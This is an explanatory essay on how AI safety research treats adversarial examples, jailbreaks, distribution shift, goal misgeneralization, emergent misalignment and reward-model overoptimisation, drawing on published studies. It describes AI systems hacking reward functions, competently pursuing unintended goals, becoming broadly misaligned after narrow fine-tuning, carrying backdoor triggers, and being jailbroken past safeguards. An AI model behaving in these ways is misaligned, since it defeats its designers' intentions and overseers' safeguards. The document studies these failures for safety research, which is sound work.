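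"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supports work on security, privacy and fairness in its introduction, but treats accidents as a different class of problem. Near the end, it lists security among several related topics, with a footnote that separates it from *abuse*. Fooling a face recognition system is a security problem, while training an AI system to break into websites is abuse. Jailbreaks don't fit this division well, because the attacker fools a legitimate system to misuse it.

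"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. A reward function often has to judge something abstract, such as whether a room is clean, and may need a neural network to learn that judgement. If the network is vulnerable to adversarial examples, some rooms will get a high score without being clean, and a robot that searches for high scores may find one. The paper therefore suggests adversarial training as one remedy, but warns that it could address only some kinds of reward hacking. The discussion of distributional shift uses natural cases, such as a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and confidently mishears noisy ones, and doesn't mention adversarial examples.

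Some security researchers were soon describing their own work as safety research. In December 2016, Goodfellow and Papernot (2016) introduced their new blog, in *Breaking things is easy*, as being about the security and privacy of machine learning. Two months later, they and four co-authors wrote OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). They still counted adversarial examples as part of security, but they also recommended them to researchers as a difficult, concrete safety problem that they could work on right away. People usually associate AI safety with future agents far more intelligent than humans, but they pointed out that simple, existing systems already behave in ways their designers didn't intend. For example, an attacker can make a Pong-playing agent move its paddle down when it should move up.

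This post is also the source of the definition that Goodfellow came to prefer, in which an attacker designs the input to cause a mistake. Although this definition requires an attacker, the argument that such inputs matter for safety depends only on the system departing from its designers' intentions. The system would do that on the same input no matter who supplied it.

The safety researcher Krakovna (2017) wrote *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. The report covered new attacks and defences, and she judged that attackers were still ahead. She called the topic security and did not argue that it belonged to AI safety. In November 2017, she and seven co-authors included adversaries in a set of safety tests for learning agents.

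*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents tests set in simulated rooms of at most 10 by 10 cells. In each test, the agent learns from a visible reward $R$, and the researchers evaluate it with a hidden score $R^*$ that measures what they want. The test is a *specification* problem if the two differ and a *robustness* problem if they are identical, since the agent then has the right objective but something may prevent it from doing well.

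Adversaries come under robustness. The agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the box that the agent is less likely to choose. Suppose the agent picks the first box with probability $p$, and both the friend and the foe have estimated $p$ correctly. The agent's chances of finding the reward are

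$$\max(p,\,1-p)\ \text{with the friend}, \qquad \min(p,\,1-p)\ \text{with the foe.}$$

An agent can win every time with the friend by always picking the same box, but against the foe its best strategy is to choose at random, which wins half the time.

The foe exploits the agent's predictability and doesn't disguise anything the agent sees, so the test measures something rather different from resistance to adversarial examples. Leike and colleagues mention adversarial examples as a related line of research. Even so, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the gridworlds with language models as the agents, still classes this test as adversarial robustness.

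Under the two-score definition, a neural network's weakness to adversarial examples can also fall into either of two categories, depending on whether the network supplies the agent's reward or its perceptions. A robot that fools its own reward network gets a high reward for something its designers don't want, so $R$ and $R^*$ differ and the problem is one of specification. An image that fools the robot's vision leaves the reward correct, so the problem is one of robustness.

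In 2018, DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, Analytics India Magazine reported. Assurance covers monitoring and controlling systems while they are in use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used the same three categories in a series of briefs on AI safety, and a 2021 brief in the series describes adversarial examples as a major challenge to robustness. In December 2020, CSET had published *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer on "machine learning cybersecurity", so policymakers could read about attacks on AI as either a safety problem or a cybersecurity problem. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

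### Adversaries as half of robustness

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gave adversaries a much larger role than the 2016 list had. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many published defences, and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on the 2016 list. They divided safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The last covers risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

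Hendrycks and colleagues divide robustness into two halves. The first is about rare events that nobody planned for. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, but it should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The second is about adversaries, such as intruders who change their behaviour to get past a detector. The group wanted researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender didn't foresee, as well as small changes to images.

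Hendrycks and colleagues grouped problems by what the defender has to do, so evasion and backdoors ended up in different parts of their agenda. They placed backdoors under monitoring, because the developer has to discover behaviour hidden in a model, and put the detection of malicious users there too. Security researchers such as Biggio and Roli instead classify attacks mainly by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of safety as wider than the one in *Concrete Problems*, since it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

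### Why study attacks in order to make AI safe?

AI safety researchers took up the concept partly to stop people from misusing AI or evading it. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a system for detecting malware or intruders fails if adversaries can fool it. They also wanted detectors that flag the use of a model for cyberattacks or weapons research. These two concerns largely merged with chat models, because a jailbreak defeats a safeguard so that the user can misuse the model.

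CSET argued that machine learning systems in safety-critical areas need to become much more reliable, and presented adversarial examples as a particularly challenging kind of input. People can't always guess which inputs will seem unfamiliar to a model, so developers who test only the cases that look difficult to a person will miss some failures. An attack algorithm searches for such failures and produces a number that researchers can compare between models. Developers can run an attack whenever they want, whereas a once-in-a-century event may never turn up in testing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that a system built to withstand adversarial worst cases might also cope better with bad luck.

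Leike and colleagues made a similar case for simple tests in general, arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a gridworld is unlikely to behave safely in the real world. But an agent that passes such a test could still fail in a more complicated environment.

The third reason, given in the OpenAI post, is that adversarial examples can reveal whether a model has learned what its designers meant. The post's main example is a photograph of a panda that a network confidently labels as a gibbon after a small change. The picture looks the same to a person, so the network must be relying on something other than what people mean by "panda". Amodei and colleagues had already described why this could matter for an agent. If a network rewards an agent for clean rooms but classifies rooms differently than we would, the agent may learn to produce the wrong kind of room. The relabelling experiments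 by Ilyas and colleagues later strengthened this argument by showing that networks can learn to classify photographs from patterns that people don't notice.

Evidence that supports one of these reasons may be irrelevant to another. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product whose attackers need undetectable changes but did not find one. This badly weakens the case for studying tiny changes as a way to prevent misuse, but it doesn't affect the argument from the panda, where the change is revealing because people can't see it. Jailbreaks are direct evidence that people can misuse a model, but weak evidence that it has learned the wrong concept, because a jailbroken model may answer a forbidden question accurately. The reliability argument depends on whether models that resist attacks also do better on unusual natural inputs, which researchers have to test by experiment.

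Many safety researchers were slow to see adversarial inputs as their problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, observes that they had often assumed robustness would be solved without special effort. It warns that vulnerable systems cause serious problems for existing alignment proposals, including those where one model oversees another. Some researchers have also proposed training a model to be safe by searching for the inputs that make it behave worst.

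### Safety and security in law and public funding

Official bodies have often treated safety and security separately. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples from the United States. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists safety and security as two separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommends that AI safety follow practice in fields such as transport and healthcare, and refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity guidance for security.

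Research funders have also treated security against adversaries as separate from other safety work. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems covered rare risks and safe generalisation to unseen situations, but explicitly excluded securing systems against adversaries, for which the defence research agency DARPA had a separate programme. A team studying stop signs under snow would therefore apply to the foundation, while a team studying stop signs with an attacker's stickers on them would apply to DARPA, even if both planned to use the same classifier.

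Safety researchers have mostly treated adversarial examples as a robustness problem, but the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts them under cybersecurity. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It uses "robustness" to mean coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and groups poisoned training data with adversarial examples under cybersecurity. An engineer who reports a "robustness" score may therefore be addressing a different requirement than they think.

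AI developers have tended to favour the word "safety" over "security". Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of AI. They concluded that developers often neglect attacks in their safety discussions. The word count is weak evidence for this, because a developer who considers jailbreaks a safety problem would naturally use that word when describing tests for them. Their stronger complaint is that such reports seldom discuss a model's adversarial vulnerabilities systematically.

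### Should safety and security stay separate?

How broadly to define AI safety became a practical question when NIST set up an AI Safety Institute. Qi and colleagues describe a US National AI Advisory Committee panel where some participants worried about expanding the definition. Others replied that the institute couldn't meet its safety objectives without a wider scope.

Khlaaf, among others, wants to keep the terms distinct, and in 2023 distinguished alignment, systems safety and security. The main argument for separating them is that accidents and attacks call for different methods. Engineers can often estimate the frequency of accidents from past data, because the causes are fairly stable. Attackers change their methods when they fail, and they can make a rare failure happen every time. Suppose system A fails on one input in 1,000, and no attacker can predict which. System B fails on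 one in a million, but only when the input contains a phrase that an attacker has discovered. B fails a thousandth as often as A in ordinary use, but the attacker can make it fail on every input by including the phrase.

An organisation that cares only about attackers might therefore reject a safeguard that is easy to add and would prevent many accidents, because someone can get around it. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers substantially more robust to common kinds of image damage. An organisation that concentrates on accidents, on the other hand, might count a low failure rate as success and overlook someone who can trigger the remaining failures on purpose.

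Separate terms can also help in negotiations between countries. The United States often found it easier to share techniques for nuclear safety than for nuclear security, because discussing security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Sharing one without the other required a clear boundary between them, but Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). Qi and colleagues worry that an international agreement on "AI safety" could run into the same difficulty, with some countries surprised to learn it covers attacks.

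Other researchers treat one field as part of the other. Hendrycks and colleagues included many security problems in their safety agenda, while some people in security, such as Thacker in 2023, count AI safety as part of AI security. The case for including security in safety is that attacks can hurt people just as accidents can. For example, an attacker could make a car misread a sign and hit someone, and a safety assessment that ignores attackers would miss that risk.

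Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages the risks of AI to state their safety and security objectives explicitly, even if not everyone defines the two terms the same way. They fear that people will otherwise overlook security because of a misunderstanding. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these cover attacks, and policymakers used to a narrower meaning might then write rules that don't. Something like this happened with medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed legislation on it in 2022.

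People disagree partly because they use two different tests. One is whether anyone is attacking, and the other is whether the harm falls on the outside world or on the system itself.

| | Harm to the outside world | Harm to the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody is attacking** | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | A robot that isn't waterproof walks into water |
| **Someone is attacking** | A jailbroken model gives a user dangerous instructions | A user extracts a model's secret instructions |

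Most people would call the top left case safety and the bottom right one security. The robot case comes from one of Leike's gridworlds, so its designers counted it as a safety problem even though the robot mainly harms itself. The jailbreak is a security problem by the first test and a safety problem by the second.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take jailbreaks. Critics say that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be of practical use, so the attack isn't a real hazard. Qi and colleagues reply that the developer intended the system to refuse, so an attacker who can remove the refusal has found a security failure even if today's answers are harmless. Both can be right about a weak model, since its safeguard can fail without causing damage. But the critics' argument weakens as models become more capable, and by then developers will need safeguards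 that work.

Qi and colleagues' proposal seems the most useful for assessing risk, because it doesn't depend on settling what the words mean. But it doesn't show a developer how to divide a limited budget between preventing accidents and stopping attackers. It can also be hard to tell an accident from an attack. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced offensive messages in 2016, some of the people provoking it may have been acting out of curiosity or for fun.

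The answer may affect who is legally responsible. In the United States, a company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for any resulting harm. But if the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's action broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that the law here is unsettled, partly because the industry has no agreed best practice for resisting such attacks.

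## Is failing under attack the same as failing on unfamiliar inputs?

Some safety researchers hoped that systems built to resist attacks would also cope better with unusual inputs that no attacker had chosen. An *out-of-distribution* input is one that would be unlikely to appear in the training data, and *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Attacks, new cameras and bad weather can all cause distribution shift.

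Shifts that involve no attacker can be just as damaging. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an image classifier on noisy photographs and then tested it on photographs with heavy noise. It labelled 57% correctly when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% on a public set with the same kind of noise, stored as compressed JPEGs. People struggle to see the difference the compression makes, and nobody designed it to fool a classifier.

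### Noise and the nearest error

Ford and colleagues argued that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. Near an image that a classifier labels correctly, there are usually altered versions that it gets wrong. Adding noise many times measures how much of the surrounding space these errors fill, while an attack looks for the closest one. If the classifier's boundary were flat, either measurement would determine the other. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an error rate $\mu$ under that noise, the L2 distance to the nearest error would be

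$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

This distance is the certified radius from randomised smoothing, where the worst case is a flat boundary and $1-\mu$ is the winning share of the votes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The size of the image doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect the typical length of the noise, which is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image made up of $n$ numbers:

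| Input | Numbers per input | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| Colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

In the last row, the noise is almost 170 times as long as the distance to the boundary, yet it crosses the boundary only 1% of the time, because only movement straight towards the boundary matters. The noise moves the image in that direction by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many other directions there are. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary. An attacker can move the image straight towards the boundary. If the change needed to reach it is spread evenly over the large image, each number changes by about 0.0006, well under one brightness level out of 255. The noise typically changes each number by about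 25 levels.

The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors in noise become rarer. If the error rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance would only double, to about 0.48.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the prediction. But the formula gives only a rough scale. A network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle, so the formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, it found an error at 0.024.

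For images that are already noisy, Ford and colleagues used a theorem that holds for any boundary. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible, so moving them further than that from a typical noisy image requires making fewer errors in noise.

Their training experiments mostly supported the link. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate in noise, and training on noise made it somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy in noise, so testing a defence on noisy images is an easy way to spot a false claim of robustness. One exception was Mądry's network for handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks but was no more accurate in noise.

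The link was weaker for other kinds of damage to an image. Adversarial training improved accuracy on blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, accuracy was 55.3% for the adversarially trained network and 85.7% for an ordinary one. Noise and blur are also artificial changes that a program can apply to any picture, so these experiments provide little evidence about photographs that differ because they were taken in a different place.

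### Does robustness carry over to new photographs?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They distinguished *synthetic* shifts, made by modifying existing images, from *natural* shifts, which use unmodified images. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over weakly or not at all to natural ones.

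They had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy first. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% on the usual test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new photographs, but it loses 14 percentage points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to classifiers with no special defence, which predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the usual ones. The *effective robustness* of a classifier $f$ is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

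$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{usual}}(f)\big)$$

One natural test was ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated the original procedure for collecting ImageNet's test images. People do about equally well on both sets, but classifiers do worse on the new one. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for the undefended classifiers. For the others, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attack and 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and similar damage.

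Training on much more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the 8.6 the trend predicted. Another network trained on the same extra images did slightly worse than the trend predicted.

The most informative exception involved video. Taori and colleagues took frames that look nearly the same to a person and scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained networks beat the trend by an average of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, on average, they still did worse on these frames than the same designs without it. A network trained against PGD also beat the trend by 22.7 points on pictures such as paintings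 and sculptures of familiar objects, and beat its undefended counterpart by 5.7.

Adjacent video frames are the natural shift most like a small perturbation, so it makes sense that adversarial training helps there. The result for artworks is harder to explain. Perhaps a network that can't rely on faint patterns has to use shapes, which a painting of an object preserves. A single score for "robustness" would hide these differences.

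The two studies are compatible. Ford's geometry applies to altered copies of one image, all with the same right answer. A new photograph of a dog differs from an old one by more than noise, and no theorem establishes how much robustness to noise should help with it. Taori and colleagues also say they don't want their result used as an argument against research on adversarial examples, which they consider a real security problem.

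### Hard photographs that nobody altered

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test that falls between an attack and an ordinary distribution shift, using only unmodified photographs that a classifier got wrong. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs from a nature website and discarded any that two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified easily. This left 8,925. They cut these to 1,452 by limiting how often the same confusion could appear, then picked 80 clear pictures by hand. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

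The photographs also fooled networks that weren't used to select them. Many of the errors came from unreliable clues, as when a network called a picture of a feeder a hummingbird. These classifiers usually correctly classify at least 90% of ordinary photographs in the same classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.7% |
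| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as much data | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a later design | 28.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 92.6% |
| Graduate students (estimate) | About 90% |

The two highest scores come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced Meta's model of that name. *IronViT* (2026) still found SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder strongest on average across five ImageNet tests, including this one. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, while most of the original networks were trained only on ImageNet's own training set. Captions don't seem to be essential, though. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results close behind the Perception Encoder's for a network first trained on images without human labels, with a simple classifier then trained on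 top.

How Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs helps explain why scores rose so far. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 were close to guessing on ImageNet-A. For stronger classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They describe a similar case with a language test called Swag. The best model scored 59% when the test was published, and a new model scored 86% two months later. In both cases, the researchers selected examples that were hard for existing models and then left the test unchanged. An attacker who could choose new examples after seeing the new model would be much harder to beat.

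Models have improved on hard photographs but are still vulnerable to attacks. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) tested CLIP, an earlier model that also learned from captioned images. CLIP labelled 74.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but 0.00% under attack, although the attack could change each colour value by only 2 levels out of 255. A version trained with the paper's defence reached 64.05% under attack. This suggests that training on a huge range of images doesn't by itself make a model resistant to attacks, though the comparison is indirect because CLIP is not the Perception Encoder.

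### Benign and malign failures

Every failure described so far in this section has been a wrong label. An AI system that takes actions can fail in a worse way, by competently pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such failures *malign* and distinguished them from *benign* failures, in which a system performs badly because it meets a situation it can't handle.

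A failure can be benign in Christiano's sense and still do terrible damage, for example if the confused system is in charge of something dangerous. His category also includes erratic behaviour that serves an outside attacker, so it is a benign failure when a network calls an altered panda a gibbon, even if someone profits from the mistake. He distinguished these failures from malign ones because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal systematically pushes the world towards that goal, and a confused system doesn't. He thought it was probably neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, but hoped that developers could rule out malign ones even in the worst case.

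He also acknowledged that the distinction can be unclear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every available plan for the one that best fits the prediction. Even a slight error in the prediction, which looks benign, may lead the search to choose a plan the person would hate.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It was trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed each time. During training, a partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.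 Doing nothing would have scored about zero, so in this case following the wrong partner skilfully was worse than getting stuck.

### Goal misgeneralization

This second failure is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses a level full of enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

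The reward was correct throughout, but running to the right earned exactly as much as going for the coin in every training level. The two goals were therefore indistinguishable in the training data, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at a random location in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

One of the follow-up tests makes it harder to say that the agent "wanted" to go right. The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got there, even though its reward estimate was highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a goal as a task that the system's actions can be seen as solving,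 which doesn't require any inner representation or desire.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They compare how probable an agent's path $\tau$ would be if it were pursuing some goal, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, with how probable it would be under a policy that isn't optimising anything, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and

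$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average in the new environment. In a small grid, an agent that walked reliably to the place where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed on this measure. An agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complicated environments, so this is more useful as a definition than as a test for large systems.

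Other examples show how ordinary the change in circumstances can be:

- **More time.** An agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this.
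- **The agent's own success.** An agent that earned points for chopping trees usually cut down the whole forest before it learned to leave some to regrow. Nobody changed its environment, but its growing skill did.
- **An easier question.** Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums with two unknown numbers, in which it asked for both values before answering. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6.

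Whether a behavior is a failure can depend on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data fit either goal, finding lines or finding yellow things, so choosing the gem was a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines.

More varied training fixed several of these examples, but only after the researchers knew which two things had always occurred together. *CoinRun* (2023) claims to solve the original problem without that knowledge. Its agent continued to learn from levels where the coin had moved, but received no reward information there. This method still requires the developer to have examples of the new situation before the agent has to act in it.

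Langosco and colleagues compare the problem with the question of whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. An image classifier that uses patterns people can't see and an agent that runs to the right have both learned something that worked throughout training. It's hard to say whether a classifier's fault is in its ability or its goal. The difference is easier to see in an agent, because its skill at crossing the level is separate from its choice of where to go.

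Shah and colleagues also include the example of InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They describe it as having learned to be informative even when that is harmful. This resembles mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues proposed as one cause of jailbreaks, because the model can answer requests that its training to refuse did not cover.

### Emergent misalignment

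In goal misgeneralization, the developer rewards the right behaviour but the system learns something else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different problem. Language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code could give misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as those about power or society. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because narrow training leads to much broader misbehaviour.

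The training in this case did teach something bad, but the effect spread surprisingly far. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews follow-up work in which other researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open models. Even training a *rank-1 adapter*, which adds a very small number of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, could be enough. The models may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, unlike a model that someone has jailbroken or trained to stop refusing.

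Fine-tuning on code can affect answers about society, possibly because it changes something the model uses for both. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree with those on unrelated test questions. This is consistent with a shared cause but doesn't prove that the shared change produces the bad answers.

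The same study gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that the model has simply adopted a bad goal. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but varying greatly from one question to another. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity on the questions before the harmful fine-tuning, so the model's earlier training seems to influence where the misbehaviour appears. A model that answers some questions badly and others well is further from Christiano's malign failure than a system with one consistent harmful aim would be.

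Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, hoping to find a version of the model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned, but they didn't find a convincing one. Other researchers have investigated adding an explicit penalty for broad changes during fine-tuning. If that works reliably, it would suggest that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, even though ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce that result.

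### Which failures does the adversarial framing describe?

The idea of an adversarial input is most useful for describing inputs that a system gets wrong, that are close to inputs it handles correctly, and that random testing would rarely find. Errors caused by noise, some kinds of blur and differences between adjacent video frames fit this description fairly well.

The idea adds much less when failures are common. ImageNetV2 is an ordinary sample of new photographs, and classifiers do worse on it than on the original test set without an optimiser searching for failures. Moving the coin in CoinRun also exposes failures without an optimiser, but somebody has to think of that test first, and an attack that adjusts pixels within a bound would not have led to it.

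The usual bounded attack also tests for a different sort of error from the one in CoinRun. It tests whether the system's answer changes when the right answer is assumed to stay the same. In CoinRun, the agent fails by keeping to its old route when the coin moves and the right route changes. Training the agent to be more stable could make this worse, as with Jia and Liang's reading systems. The error-region definition does cover this failure, because it counts any answer that is wrong for the new input as an error.

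Even under that definition, an error rate counts all failures equally. An agent that gets stuck and one that skilfully follows the wrong partner both fail the test, but they call for different responses and may cause very different amounts of harm. Christiano's distinction captures this difference, unlike robust accuracy.

Emergent misalignment fits poorly for another reason, since ordinary questions can bring it out and the cause lies in the training data. It is more like poisoning than evasion, although the developer may have chosen the data without intending harm. It is closer to adversarial inputs if the misbehaviour depends on a rare condition. Researchers have induced emergent misalignment in reasoning models through backdoor fine-tuning, and tests without the trigger could miss it.

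## Can there be an adversary when nobody is attacking?

An attacker searches for a system's failures, and training an AI system is also a search. Developers commonly train chat models using a *reward model*, a learned model that scores their outputs. The training algorithm reinforces outputs that score well. Some of these are better than earlier outputs, but others score well only because of errors in the reward model.

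To compare this with an attack, write the score that a grader gives to an answer $y$ as

$$\hat r(y) = r(y) + e(y)$$

where $r$ is the answer's true quality and $e$ is the grader's error. An attacker who wants to fool the grader looks for an answer with a large error. Training looks for a large total, so it increases the error whenever that is easier than increasing the quality. Nobody has to intend this, and the system producing the answers needn't know that a grader exists.

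In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues described adversarial robustness as an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. They didn't think this was limited to machine learning, since people can also fool a hand-written program or a human guard. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and Keith Hoskin introduced the modern wording in 1996.

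### How much optimisation can a reward model take?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimisation is too much for language models, a threshold that Goodhart's law doesn't give. Using human raters would have required a huge number of ratings, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They had the gold model compare pairs of answers, and used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

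The simplest method tested was *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The language model's weights never change, so the only optimisation is the selection.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the selected answers had moved from the model's usual ones with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

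Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of an answer before optimisation and $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score is zero at the start because they set the original model's average to zero. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, that means a peak at 2.5 and a return to zero at 5:

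| Answers to choose from ($n$) | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and losing it all again would take more samples than anyone could generate. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the original data.

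Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each update starts from the result of the last. The gold score then followed a different curve, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, with its own constants. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to produce the same improvement, and also to do the same damage, so $d$ isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked similar.

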